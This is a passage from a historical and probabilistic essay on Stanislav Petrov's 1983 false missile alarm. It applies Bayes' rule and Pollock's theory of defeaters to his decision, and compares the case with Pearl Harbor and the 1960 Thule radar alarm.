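
The early models focused on how long alarms took to resolve. Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey treated alarms as arriving at random. If one lasted past the point at which a country must launch its missiles or lose them, their model counted it as the start of a war. Marsh objected that they had counted display conferences as false alarms and had assumed that retaliation would be automatic, which left out the people who make the decision.

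Michael Wallace, Crissey and Sennott then published the best-known estimate in *Accidental Nuclear War* (1986). They assumed that in a serious crisis both superpowers would adopt launch on warning, which means firing missiles on sensor warning alone, before any warhead has exploded. They concluded from NORAD's data that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of lengthy crises.

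A model of this type can produce such a high figure when leaders have little time to decide. If alarms take y minutes to resolve on average, and resolution times follow an exponential distribution, the chance that an alarm is still unresolved after w minutes is e^(−w/y). The *Appendix and Supplement* by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) gives 3.5 minutes as the most likely average resolution time. It puts the time American leaders have to decide on launch on warning at about 20 minutes if the apparent attack comes from land-based missiles, and a little over 3 minutes if it comes from submarines. The chance that a given alarm outlasts the decision time is then about 0.3 percent for land-based missiles and 40 percent for submarines. At the average rate for 1977 to 1983, there would be about a dozen serious display conferences in a 30-day crisis. The chance that at least one would outlast the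 decision time is under 4 percent if all of them concerned land-based missiles, and about 99 percent if all concerned submarines. The result depends almost entirely on how much time the leaders have, so "about 50%" is a poor measure of the quality of the sensors.

The estimate of Wallace and colleagues also assumes a crisis, and they did not estimate how often crises happen. Barrett and colleagues tried to fill that gap with a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an unwanted event down into the combinations of conditions that could cause it. On one branch, a false alarm must reach the middle stage in calm times, officers must pass it on to the national leaders, and the leaders must decide to launch. The model treats false alarms as independent events with a constant average rate, so with an average of x alarms a year, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−xt).

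Few of the inputs are known precisely, so the paper gave each one a range of values and ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn from those ranges. For the annual chance of a US-Russian crisis, the range was 0 to 6 percent, with 2 percent most likely, which amounts to counting the Cuban missile crisis as one event in 50 years. The average probability of inadvertent nuclear war was 2 percent a year, and the median was 0.9 percent. The 90 percent interval ran from 0.02 to 7 percent, so its upper end is 350 times its lower end. If leaders would never act on a false alarm in calm times, the average falls to 1 percent and the interval widens.

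The weakest inputs are the estimates of whether leaders would launch. The authors knew of only one case in which an alarm had led a leader to consider a nuclear response, when Russian radars picked up a Norwegian research rocket in 1995. They assumed at first that every probability of launching was equally likely, then updated because no one launched in that case. This gives an average chance of one in three that leaders would launch on a similar alarm in calm times. For a crisis they had no case to update on, so the average stays at one in two. Both figures come more from the starting assumption than from evidence about leaders. The method also has an odd side effect. If there have been fewer false alarms, there have been fewer occasions on which officers declined to report one to their superiors, so the model gives a higher chance that they will report the next one.

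The model also assumes that the Soviet system worked much like the American one and that Soviet leaders might have launched before any warhead exploded. Podvig thinks they would have waited for explosions, and if he is right, the model overstates the danger on the Soviet side. The model's authors say that readers should give more weight to the ranges and trends than to any single number. Two of them, Baum and Barrett, later wrote *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* with Robert de Neufville. That paper includes false alarms among 14 interrelated scenarios for how a nuclear war could begin.

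### Can a unique event have a base rate?

One could object that this calculation depends on a prior probability nobody can know. The United States had never launched a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, so there was no past frequency from which to derive a chance of 1 in 10,000. Someone could therefore use Bayes' rule to justify either trusting or dismissing the alarm by choosing a high or low prior.

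This objection affects only one of the three inputs, the prior probability of an attack. There are no past attacks from which to estimate it, though their absence is some evidence about how likely one is. False alarms recur, so one can count them, although the American figures show that the total depends heavily on what one includes. One can also test detection on real missiles, as NORAD did whenever the Soviet Union launched one.

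Barrett and colleagues use a standard formula for events that have not yet happened. If something has not happened in n independent trials, one can be 95 percent confident that its chance per trial is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. They apply this to the 37 years from 1975 to 2012 and get an upper limit of 8 percent a year for inadvertent nuclear war. For an attack on the Soviet Union, the same formula gives an upper limit of about 1 in 4,600 a night, because about 13,900 nights had passed without one between August 1945 and September 1983.

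Estimates of the total risk of nuclear war suggest a lower prior. In *What Are the Odds?*, Lundgren (2013) used Bayes' rule and other statistical reasoning to examine 66 years of crises, accidents and possible conventional wars, and put the expected probability of nuclear war in that period at more than 50 percent. A probability of exactly 50 percent, spread evenly, would be about 1 percent a year, or 1 in 35,000 a night, for wars started by either side. With that prior and the example's other numbers, the chance of an attack after the alarm would be under 3 percent.

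Most nights since 1945 have been quiet, so an officer who thinks he is in a crisis will want to compare his night with other crisis nights. An event's apparent probability depends on which group of events we compare it with, which is known as the reference class problem. The Cuban missile crisis lasted between 13 and 30 days, depending on whether we go by the tension among leaders or the military's alert level. Thirteen nights without an attack give an upper limit of 21 percent on the chance of an attack each night, and 30 nights give about 10 percent. The historical record therefore can't rule out a chance of 1 in 100 on a night of acute crisis, though it does for the Cold War in general. A chance of 1 in 100 every night would make the probability of war within a year about 97 percent.

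American procedure dealt with this choice rather bluntly. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command and control quoted in the supplement by Barrett and colleagues, wrote that NORAD in effect gave strategic intelligence the same weight as the satellites or the radars. Positive indications from any two of the three justified a high-confidence assessment. This makes some Bayesian sense, because evidence that the enemy is preparing for war should raise the prior. But tension does not make a satellite less prone to error, and Blair saw the danger that high tension and one false alarm could together produce a confident report of an attack. The danger is greater if the tension is partly a misjudgement. Soviet leaders in 1983 had been expecting an attack for two years, so an officer who took his prior from them would have found the alarm very convincing.

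An analyst can also build a prior without choosing a reference class. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) describes a method in which the analyst assigns probabilities to an adversary's intentions and capabilities, uses them to work out how a crisis might develop, and revises the result as each signal arrives. The paper illustrates the method with the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, which was as unique as any event Petrov had to consider. The starting probabilities are still judgements, and sensible ones are easier to choose in hindsight. But the analyst must state each judgement separately, which lets others dispute it.

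A more modest reply is to use a range of priors instead of a single number. Hellman argues in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that because the possible failure rates of deterrence vary so widely, even an order-of-magnitude estimate might help the debate. With a likelihood ratio of 950, Petrov's alarm was more likely real than false if the prior probability of an attack exceeded about 1 in 950. This threshold is close to the false-alarm rate as long as the system detects nearly all attacks. Whether the alarm was probably real therefore depends on whether an attack that night was more likely than a false alarm of this kind.

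That comparison is much easier to think about than the probability of nuclear war in isolation. It also shows how low a false alarm rate one would have to assume to trust the alarm on an ordinary night. To establish from experience alone that such false alarms happened less than once in 100,000 nights, the Soviet Union would have needed about 300,000 nights without one, or about 820 years. It had run the system in full service for nine months. Even with no false alarms in that time, the same formula would have allowed a rate as high as one in about 90 nights. Anyone who believed in the much lower rate had to rely on the designers' calculations, which could not include errors the designers had overlooked.

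The prior probability of an attack is harder to estimate, because there were reasons to think September 1983 was more dangerous than most months. But at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, an attack would have been the more likely explanation only if the danger that night was more than about five times the upper limit estimated from all the nights since 1945. Tension between the superpowers was high, but there was no confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis to justify assuming such a large increase.

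Petrov's own estimate of a 50-50 chance that the alarm was real looks surprisingly high in this light. If he based it on the alarm alone, he was treating an attack that night as about as likely as a false alarm of this kind. If he had also weighed the small number of missiles and his doubts about the system, which both counted against an attack, then the alarm by itself must have seemed to him more likely real than not.

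## Technical knowledge as a reason to doubt the warning

Petrov helped write the software that raised the alarm, and two of his reasons for doubting the warning came from that work. He thought the system was "raw", and he found it suspicious that the target had passed so many of the computer's checks. Philosophers distinguish reasons like these, which concern whether to believe the computer, from evidence about what the Americans were doing.

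### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

Most everyday reasoning is defeasible, meaning new information can make a conclusion unreasonable even though all the original evidence still stands. In *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, the philosopher John Pollock (2001) calls such information a defeater. It can be a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think the conclusion false, or an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion.

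His example of undercutting is an object that looks red, which is a reason to believe it is red. If you then learn that red lights are shining on it, you lose that reason, because red light can make things look red when they aren't. But you haven't gained a reason to think the object is some other colour, since red things look red in red light too.

Testimony works the same way. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock imagines an ornithologist, Herbert, who says that not all swans are white, and a reliable acquaintance, Simon, who says that Herbert is incompetent. If Simon is right, Herbert's word is no longer a reason to believe anything about swans, though Herbert could still be right by accident.

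A trustworthy observer in Montana who could see that no missile had left its silo would have given Petrov a rebutting defeater, which is evidence that the warning was false. Evidence that the computer often mistook other things for missiles would have given him an undercutting defeater. It would have weakened his reason to trust the warning without showing that the warning was false, because a real missile would also have set off the siren.

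Pollock uses his own rules to calculate the strength of arguments, but his distinction also fits Bayes' rule. A rebutting defeater is new evidence with a likelihood ratio below 1, so it lowers the odds of an attack, whatever they were before. An undercutting defeater moves the likelihood ratio of the alarm itself towards 1. At exactly 1, the alarm is as likely without an attack as with one, so undercutting alone can return the officer to the probability he started from but cannot take him below it.

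Scott Sturgeon argues that an undercutting defeater has force only together with a belief about what one's original belief is based on. On this view, news of the red lights should not trouble someone who thinks he learned the object's colour from a label. Casullo (2018) rejects this view in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters* and defends Pollock. The dispute makes no difference to Petrov, who knew that the alarm came from the satellites and the computer alone. It could matter for a general higher up who thought the alarm was also based on radar data. He might have heard that the satellite software was unreliable and still believed the alarm.

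### What Petrov knew about the system

Petrov was well placed to have an undercutting defeater, a reason to doubt that the warning was reliable. The Daily Kos blog post *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013) reports that he had been developing the system's algorithms since the 1970s, and Time credits him with helping to design and install the command centre. He told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that the others were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders.

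The system's record supports his low opinion of it. Podvig, drawing on the memoirs of the missile-defence commander Votintsev, writes that spacecraft malfunctions and software problems plagued the programme, even after the system entered service in 1982. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite carried an explosive charge that went off if the satellite lost contact with the ground. Eleven of 31 satellites destroyed themselves this way before engineers removed the charges in 1983. The Soviet Union launched two more satellites in 1983 before the alarm. One never reached its working orbit, and the other blew up in August after less than four months.

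However, most of these failures made the system more likely to miss an attack, not more likely to raise a false alarm, because a failed satellite reports nothing. Missing more attacks makes an alarm weaker evidence of an attack, but not by much. In the worked example above, the likelihood ratio was 950. If the system detected only half of attacks instead of 95 percent, the ratio would still be 500. If instead false alarms were ten times as common, it would fall to 95.

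The software problems are more relevant because software can report a launch that never happened, but Podvig does not describe them in detail. The complaints that Petrov's interviewers recorded are also general. They are about haste and flaws, not an earlier night when the computer made the same mistake.

Petrov's later account may also reflect hindsight. He called the system "raw" in 1999, long after the commission had blamed the software. By then engineers had found further bugs in it, according to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. He also had a personal stake. According to Forden and colleagues, he believed the investigators had tried to make him a scapegoat, blaming human error rather than admitting that flawed equipment had gone into service too soon. That grievance would naturally lead him to remember the system as bad from the start. Podvig's account makes it likely that Petrov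 was right about the system, but it doesn't show how much his doubts about it influenced him in the first five minutes. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* treats those doubts as secondary to the small number of missiles, and Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* says he decided "largely on a guess".

### Was the alarm too clean?

Petrov's other technical reason for doubt was the number of checks a target had to pass. He told the BBC that there were 28 or 29 after the system identified a target, and that he "was not quite sure it was possible, under those circumstances".

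A result can be too good to trust. If twenty witnesses describe a car crash in identical words, a detective will suspect that someone coached them. Truthful witnesses would rarely agree so exactly, because honest memories differ, but coached witnesses nearly always would. The detective needs both facts, because if coaching were impossible, the matching accounts would just be a surprising coincidence.

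We can put invented numbers on Petrov's case. Suppose a real missile has a 95 percent chance of passing each of 28 checks, and that the checks are independent of one another. It will then pass all 28 only about 24 percent of the time. Now compare two ways in which a false alarm could arise:

- A fault makes the program skip the checks and mark them all as passed. This produces a perfect score every time, so a perfect score favours the fault over a missile by about 4 to 1.
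- Something natural resembles a missile slightly and passes each check half of the time. It will pass all 28 about once in 270 million attempts, so a perfect score is overwhelming evidence for a missile.

Whether the perfect score should have worried Petrov therefore depends on how likely he thought the first kind of fault was. Such faults do happen. Forden recounts in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that the American training tape of 1979 made a convincing Soviet attack appear on the displays, because its makers had designed it to look realistic.

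In June 1980, a faulty chip made the displays show two missiles, then none, then 200, and the numbers at different command posts did not always agree. Many officers took this alarm less seriously than the one in 1979, and they were right to, because a real attack would not have produced such erratic and inconsistent numbers.

If passing every check makes an attack less likely than the siren alone suggested, then failing some of them must make it more likely. An officer can't consistently treat both results as signs of a false alarm. Petrov's argument therefore depends on whether he would have been more inclined to believe the alarm if the target had failed three or four checks, which his interviewers do not seem to have asked. If he would have, the perfect score was real evidence for him that the alarm was false. If he would have taken the failed checks as a sign of malfunction too, he was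 explaining away strong evidence, because no result could have convinced him.

If, as he described, a target had to pass every check before the computer would sound the alarm, then every alarm came with a perfect score, and the score gave him no evidence beyond the alarm itself. Perhaps he meant instead that the checks were so strict that a real missile would rarely pass them all. That is a coherent reason for doubt. With the numbers above, the system would detect 24 percent of missiles instead of 95 percent, and the probability of an attack in the worked example would fall from 9 percent to about 2 percent. But it would be odd for one of the system's own engineers to believe that it would miss about three missiles out of four.

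The checks were probably not independent, since they all examined the same signal. A good imitation of rocket exhaust would pass many of them together and be rated "highest", and Petrov could not tell it from real exhaust by the score. This is the weaker of his two technical reasons, and it appears in an interview he gave thirty years after the event.

### How sunlight could look like a missile

According to Time, Petrov and his colleagues at Serpukhov-15 learned what had set off the alarm only after a six-month investigation. Petrov compared the cause to a child playing with a vanity mirror and happening to flash sunlight into the centre of the system's eye.

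The satellites looked for the infrared light of rocket exhaust, but clouds and snow also reflect infrared from sunlight. The satellites reduced this problem by looking along the edge of the Earth. Forden explains that a missile would appear against the blackness of space once it had climbed five or ten miles, and that sunlight reflected from clouds or snow had to cross a long stretch of atmosphere, which would absorb much of it.

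To get this view of a Minuteman missile, a satellite had to be no more than about 12 degrees above the horizon as seen from the point where the missile's engines stopped. Each satellite was in the right position for about six hours a day. Podvig thinks the designers had practical as well as optical reasons for this arrangement. A satellite in a fixed position over the United States would have been out of sight of any ground station on Soviet territory. One placed further east, where Soviet stations could reach it, would have cost more to launch, which made little sense when satellites lasted only about two years.

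Forden and colleagues explain how the arrangement could have failed. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, so only a little of it reaches any one satellite. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that clouds acted like mirrors, sending most of the light in one direction (specular reflection). A satellite in its path would receive many times more light than it would from ordinary scattering. If the clouds were also high, the light would pass through less air on its way out, so the atmosphere would absorb less of it. The shallow viewing angle, which normally suppressed the background light, would then have made it far brighter.

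The theory also explains why the computer reported five launches one after another instead of a single flash. As the angles changed, different clouds would have begun to reflect the light.

Some parts of this explanation are better established than others. Podvig attributes the alarm to software that could not cope with reflected sunlight, citing an analysis by Forden. Petrov also blamed the sun's reflection. Forden and colleagues calculated the alignment of the sun, the satellite and Malmstrom. The high clouds and the mirror-like reflection are inferences. The article introduces them as what "the guess now is", later calls them "speculations", and cites no weather observations from Montana. It adds that the Soviet Union began using a satellite with a second viewing angle the year after the alarm, which would fit the theory. But Podvig notes that the Soviet Union had registered orbital positions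 for such satellites in 1981, so the plan probably predates the alarm.

It is also unclear whether the designers should have foreseen this effect. Forden and colleagues call it unexpected. In his own article, Forden more cautiously writes that this is "hard to know" and that the alignment may have been the first since the system became operational. But the satellites had been watching the missile fields since early 1981 and had already passed through two autumn equinoxes, though perhaps without the right clouds in the right place.

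The designers did know that sunlight could cause trouble. Podvig writes that they gave the satellites overlapping views partly so that direct sunlight or reflections from clouds would not blind all of them at once. They could have foreseen that glare might hide a missile without foreseeing that it might look like one. But RFE/RL reports that the system had a program meant to filter out such misleading reflections, which failed. If this is right, the designers had foreseen this problem too and believed they had solved it.

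Petrov, as a senior member of the algorithms department, may well have known about such a filter, but he had no way of knowing that it had just failed. On Pollock's account, knowing of the failure would have mattered a great deal. If a system's reports are usually right, but usually wrong when the satellite, the clouds and the sun are in line, someone who knows that they are in line should go by the system's record in that situation rather than its general record. Learning of the alignment would have given Petrov the same kind of reason to doubt the warning as learning that the red lights are on gives the observer in Pollock's example.

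### A system built to detect a massive attack

The satellites had another limitation, which Petrov may have known about. Podvig concludes that the Soviet warning system could detect a massive attack but could not reliably detect individual launches. He attributes this partly to technical difficulties and partly to the designers' aim, which was to detect an attack large enough to threaten the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate. A few missiles could not do that, so the designers accepted a system that might miss them.

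Podvig's finding gives only limited support for the conclusion that Petrov should have distrusted a report of only five launches, because it concerns real launches the system might miss, not false ones it might report. It also gives some support for the opposite conclusion, since satellites that could overlook missiles might have detected only five from a larger attack.

A better argument is that the system had not been watching the operational missile fields for long. Until 1981 the satellites flew on tracks further west, from which they could not see those fields. Podvig thinks they were most likely watching American test launches from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. Those tests would have shown the engineers what a real launch looked like, but not how sunlight behaved over Montana. After the satellites moved to their operational tracks, they were watching silos that provided no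 test launches for comparison. By September 1983 the engineers had therefore had only about two and a half years to discover what else in Montana might look like a missile.

### Distrust without a diagnosis

Petrov distrusted the system in general, believing that it had flaws and might be wrong, but he had not identified a particular fault affecting this alarm. He did not know, for example, that the satellite was receiving reflected sunlight.

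An obvious objection is that the system had been raw since it entered service and would have been just as raw on the night of a real attack. If its rawness was reason enough to call this alarm false, it would also have been reason enough to call a true one false. An officer who reasoned this way would have no use for the satellites' warnings.

The objection works against anyone who takes distrust as a reason to reject an alarm outright. But distrust can also weaken an alarm as evidence without cancelling it. Pollock revised his earlier theory in a 2001 paper to allow for this, arguing that a defeater too weak to defeat an inference can still reduce the support for its conclusion.

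Suppose Petrov's distrust led him to expect a false alarm of this kind on 1 night in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. The likelihood ratio would fall from 950 to 95, so the alarm would still be strong evidence of an attack. What he should then believe depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand:

| Chance of attack that night | Probability of attack after the alarm, before adding distrust | After adding distrust |
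|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 49% |

The two officers share the same distrust, but one ends up almost sure that the alarm is false and the other undecided. The undecided officer started with a higher probability of attack, and he ends up with almost exactly the even odds that Petrov remembered. The distrust is not evidence against an attack for either officer. The first is confident because an attack was so unlikely to begin with, and his distrust only keeps the alarm from outweighing that.

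The first officer would still dismiss every alarm of this kind on every quiet night, including a true one. But he would have done the same without the extra distrust, at 9 percent, because a new satellite system with an uncertain false-alarm rate cannot establish on its own that a surprise attack has begun. Unlike an officer who ignores all alarms, he could still change his mind if he received further evidence.

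More launch reports from the same satellite would not do much to settle a doubt about its software, because the fault that had produced five false reports could produce more. Forden writes that if the reflections had produced hundreds of apparent launches, the Soviet Union might have launched its own missiles by mistake. He also suggests that the Soviet command may have been reluctant to start a war based on data from such a new system, in which case Petrov was not the only one with doubts.

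Pollock accepts that several defeaters, or reasons for doubt, may jointly defeat an argument that none of them could defeat alone, though only in a limited range of cases. Combining Petrov's technical doubts did not add much to their strength because they overlapped too much. The rush into service was a reason to expect flaws in the software, and those flaws were a reason to distrust its checks, so these doubts were steps in a single argument.

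His crew also spent part of those few minutes looking for a fault and did not find one. The American officers in June 1980 had displays that contradicted one another, which pointed to an equipment problem. Petrov had no such sign of a fault, which should have made him a little more inclined to believe the alarm. If the crew's checks would have exposed half of the faults that could cause an alarm like this, finding nothing doubled the likelihood ratio from 95 to 190. For an officer who started by putting the probability of an attack at 1 in 100, that would have raised it from 49 percent after the alarm to about 66 percent after the checks.

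## The expectation that a nuclear attack would be massive

The small number of missiles reported was evidence against an attack, provided that a real attack would almost certainly have been larger. Petrov's doubts about the software could only make the alarm less credible. According to Physics Today, he later called the number of missiles the main reason for his conclusion. WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017) traces this reasoning to his training, which had taught him to expect an all-out assault.

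### From "not a first strike" to "not an attack"

Spelled out, the argument that Petrov gave The Washington Post has four steps:

1. A rational American first strike would aim to disarm the Soviet Union, which means destroying so much of its nuclear force that it could not retaliate effectively.
2. Disarming the Soviet Union would take hundreds of missiles.
3. The screen shows five.
4. So this is probably not a first strike.

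To report that there was no attack at all, Petrov also had to assume that the United States would not attack for any purpose that needed fewer missiles. He came closest to saying so when he remarked that "you can do little damage with just five missiles". That depends on what counts as damage. The smallest Minuteman warhead was more than ten times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, so five missiles could have destroyed several cities, though they could have destroyed at most a tiny fraction of the Soviet nuclear arsenal.

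The claim that disarming the Soviet Union would take hundreds of missiles is the least doubtful part of the argument. The country had about 1,400 missiles in silos, as well as missile submarines. Podvig (2003) writes in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* that the Soviet military were apparently confident they could retaliate after a small attack.

The claim about the aim of a first strike is weaker. Podvig notes that American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough for a disarming strike. He also cites a Soviet document that assumed only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. If the planners were right, no American president could have expected to disarm the Soviet Union, however many missiles he used. This makes an attack of any size less likely, which supports Petrov's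 judgment. But it also weakens the inference from the small number of missiles, because an attacker must then have had some other aim, which may have required fewer of them.

More than five missiles could also have been in flight. The satellites watched for land-based launches from American territory and could not see the areas where American submarines patrolled. From Serpukhov-15, five Minutemen accompanied by a hundred submarine missiles would have looked the same as five Minutemen alone. That combination would have been strange, though, because the Minutemen were more accurate than the submarine missiles of the time and better suited to destroying silos. Podvig writes that a massive attack "had to involve land-based missiles".

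### Reasons to attack with only a few missiles

A few missiles might be enough to kill the Soviet leadership. Soviet planners took this danger seriously and, according to Podvig, built backup command centres and a system called Perimeter, whose command missiles could send launch orders directly to the silos if the normal chain of command failed. But Montana would have been a poor launch site for such a strike, because the leaders would have had up to half an hour to leave Moscow. Missiles from a submarine near the Soviet coast would have arrived much sooner and without any warning from the satellites.

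Another possibility is a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere, which produces a pulse that can damage electronics and power lines over a wide area. In 1962 an American test about 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. One or two warheads might therefore have disrupted Soviet communications just before the main attack. Here too, a submarine would have given less warning. The main attack would have had to follow closely to benefit from the confusion.

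American policy is the most direct counterexample. In January 1974 President Nixon ordered planners to prepare limited nuclear options, which were small strikes on selected targets that kept most of the force in reserve. These strikes were meant to show resolve or stop an enemy advance without starting an all-out exchange. President Carter's 1980 directive on nuclear targeting kept the idea. A five-missile strike was therefore compatible with official American thinking, and it could serve its purpose without disarming the enemy.

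However, planners mostly imagined using these options in a war that had already begun, for example if NATO was losing in Europe. With no war or crisis under way, a limited strike could not have stopped an enemy advance or backed up a demand. It would also have been extremely dangerous. Podvig writes that by the early 1980s almost all Western observers believed the Soviet Union might launch its missiles on warning. A president who shared this belief would have had to expect full retaliation for a strike that left the Soviet arsenal almost intact.

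The launches could also have been real but accidental or unauthorised. The system reported only five, all from the same base, which fits a local mishap better than a national war plan. In that case the alarm would be correct even though the United States was not attacking, and the difference would matter a great deal to Soviet leaders. Podvig, citing a 2002 interview, says they might not have retaliated against a single launch or even a single nuclear explosion, presumably because they would have taken it for an accident. But they could not have contacted Washington about an accident if their own officers had told them that no missiles were coming. The best argument against an accidental or unauthorised launch is that five missiles would have had to go wrong within minutes of each other.

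The missing step therefore probably holds, but not always. The United States could have attacked with five missiles in several ways, but most of them made little sense with missiles launched from Montana, and a limited strike was unlikely to make sense unless a war was already under way.

### One missile, five missiles and no sixth

When the first siren sounded, the screen showed one missile. Every attack starts with a first missile, so the count gave almost no indication yet of how large the attack would be. According to Physics Today, Petrov already had a hunch that the warning was false and held to it when the other four appeared. If that is right, his first suspicion must have come from something other than the number of missiles, and the argument about numbers supported it only later.

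Soviet procedures treated several launches as more serious than one, as the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) also notes. This was sensible because repeated reports make some innocent explanations less likely. A momentary glitch or an accident with one missile might produce one launch report, but would be unlikely to produce five over several minutes. After the fifth report, the main remaining possibilities were a persistent fault, a small attack and the beginning of a large one.

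Observers could distinguish a small attack from the beginning of a large one only by waiting. If a massive attack involved 300 land-based missiles launched at a steady rate over ten minutes, 120 would be in the air after four minutes. A satellite that detected only half of them would have picked up about 60, so the chance of seeing just five would be practically zero. If the attacker spread the launches over an hour, the same satellite would have detected about ten after four minutes, and the chance of seeing five or fewer would be around 7 percent. But an hour would be far too slow for a disarming strike, since the first warheads would land when only half the missiles had been launched.

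The argument therefore depends on how long the screen stayed at five, which none of the accounts gives. The reports took up a few of the five minutes in which Petrov decided, so he may have had very little time to notice that there was no sixth missile. The absence of a sixth would have been much better evidence ten minutes later. An attacker might also stagger the launches so that all the warheads arrive together, or fire a few missiles at the warning system first and hold back the rest.

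### What the number does to the odds

The worked example in the section on reliability left out the number of missiles. It put the odds of an attack after the alarm at 0.095 to 1, or about 9 percent. Suppose that the probability of an alarm showing only five missiles is 0.02 if there is an attack and 0.5 if the system is at fault. The likelihood ratio is then 0.02 divided by 0.5, or 0.04, which lowers the odds to about 0.004 to 1, a probability of about 0.4 percent.

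These numbers are also invented. Nearly all of the 0.02 has to come from small attacks, because a massive attack would almost never show up as five missiles. If one attack in ten would be small, and one small attack in five would appear on the screen as five missiles, the figure is 0.02. An officer who took limited options more seriously might think that a third of all attacks would be small. That would raise the figure to about 0.07, and the odds would fall to 0.013 instead of 0.004. The possibility of a limited strike therefore weakens the argument but does not come close to refuting it.

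The 0.5 is at least as uncertain, because a fault can produce a warning of any number of missiles. The American false alarms that displayed thousands of missiles show that judging a warning by its size can also make a false alarm seem real.

Political tension has a different effect. It makes an attack more likely before any alarm sounds, so it raises the prior probability, while the number of missiles changes the odds afterwards. Applying the same ratio of 0.04 to all four cases from the earlier example gives:

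| Chance of attack that night | Chance of such a false alarm that night | Probability of attack after the alarm | After counting only five missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 28% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 28% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 97% |

An officer who believed that war was close and that his equipment almost never gave false alarms should have expected an attack even with only five missiles on the screen. To offset the small number of missiles, tension would have had to make an attack about 25 times as likely, raising the chance from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 400.

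Autumn 1983 was tense. Besides the airliner and the coming NATO exercise, The Washington Post mentions Western naval manoeuvres close to the Soviet submarine bases in the Barents Sea. But the Soviet military used "period of tensions" in a narrower sense. Podvig explains that they expected such a period to come before any use of nuclear weapons and to give them hours or days to put their forces on higher alert. No such period had occurred by 26 September, and Podvig thinks this expectation helped Petrov judge that a massive first strike was not credible.

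That judgement is about the prior probability of an attack, and Petrov could have been right about it even if he was wrong about the size of an attack. But the two are related, because a limited strike is much more plausible in the middle of a crisis than out of the blue. In a real crisis, an officer should therefore treat a small number of missiles as weaker evidence of a false alarm. The quiet on 26 September made an attack less likely, but it also increased the chance that any attack would be a big one.

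If Petrov had already allowed for the number of missiles when he put the odds at 50-50, a ratio of 0.04 implies that he started with about a 96 percent chance that the attack was real. Either he found the alarm extremely convincing at first, or the number influenced him much less that night than his later explanations suggest. The second seems more likely to me, because he also described the decision as partly a guess.

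### A true warning at Pearl Harbor

Expectations can also lead an officer to dismiss a real attack. On the morning of 7 December 1941, Privates Joseph Lockard and George Elliott were operating a mobile radar at Opana, on the northern tip of Oahu, Hawaii. Their shift ended at seven, but they left the set on because the truck taking them to breakfast had not arrived. At 7:02 they detected an echo from something 136 miles away.

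Lockard first thought the radar was faulty, according to the Army Pearl Harbor Board's *Testimony of First Lt. Joseph Lockard*. The echo was the largest he had ever seen and looked like the set's own main pulse. He checked the equipment, found nothing wrong and concluded that it was some sort of flight. He and the other operator telephoned the information centre, where the staff who plotted the reports had already left. The switchboard operator found an officer and reported back that it was all right. Lockard insisted on speaking to the officer and told him the direction, distance and apparent size. He got the same answer, and the two men argued "as far as we thought was reasonably safe".

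The officer was Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, a fighter pilot on his second shift at the centre. In *Testimony of Lieutenant Kermit A. Tyler*, from the Roberts Commission, the first official inquiry, he recalled thinking for a moment and replying, "Well, don't worry about it." He had seen the plotting board in use only once before and admitted he had very little idea what his duties were.

Tyler had a reason for his answer. A friend in the bomber force had told him that a local radio station played Hawaiian music nonstop when bombers were flying in from the mainland, to help them navigate. According to the National WWII Museum's *Kermit Tyler*, he had heard such music on his way to work, and the aircraft were approaching on almost a direct line from San Francisco. He concluded that they were American B-17s. A flight of B-17s was due that morning, as the National Park Service's *Opana Mobile Radar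 Site* also indicates. The Japanese attack began at 7:55, about 40 minutes after the call. Several boards of inquiry examined Tyler's conduct, and none found him negligent.

Tyler's expectation was true and fairly well supported, but it didn't fit the size of the echo. About a dozen B-17s were on their way, whereas the first Japanese wave had more than 180 aircraft. Radar of that period could not count them, but Lockard knew he had never seen such a large echo. Tyler lacked the experience to know what this meant, and he already had an explanation for aircraft coming from that direction and did not ask. Petrov's argument was better in this respect, because the size of the reported attack was what he found hard to explain.

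The analysts in Washington made a mistake closer to Petrov's first premise. They assumed that Japan would attack the United States only to fight a full-scale war, which it could not hope to win against a country with ten times its industrial capacity. RANE's *Pearl Harbor an Intelligence Failure That Lives in Infamy* (2016) says that Japan had the more limited aim of weakening the United States, and felt it had to act before the American embargo exhausted its supplies. An attack seemed irrational to the analysts because they had not considered this aim. CIA's *Pearl Harbor Estimating* also blames the failure largely on a faulty stereotype of the enemy. Petrov's instructors could have made a similar error about the Americans.

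### The moon over Thule and a rocket from Norway

On 5 October 1960, an American radar at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. It had picked up its own signals, reflected by the rising moon. According to a press article carried by the National Security Archive, the report made little sense at the time because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

Petrov's argument would have led to the wrong conclusion at Thule, because the apparent attack was as big as anyone could have expected. The political situation made the attack implausible, since Khrushchev would hardly have started a nuclear war while he was in one of the enemy's largest cities. His visit was therefore strong evidence of a false alarm, and it did not depend on how the radar worked.

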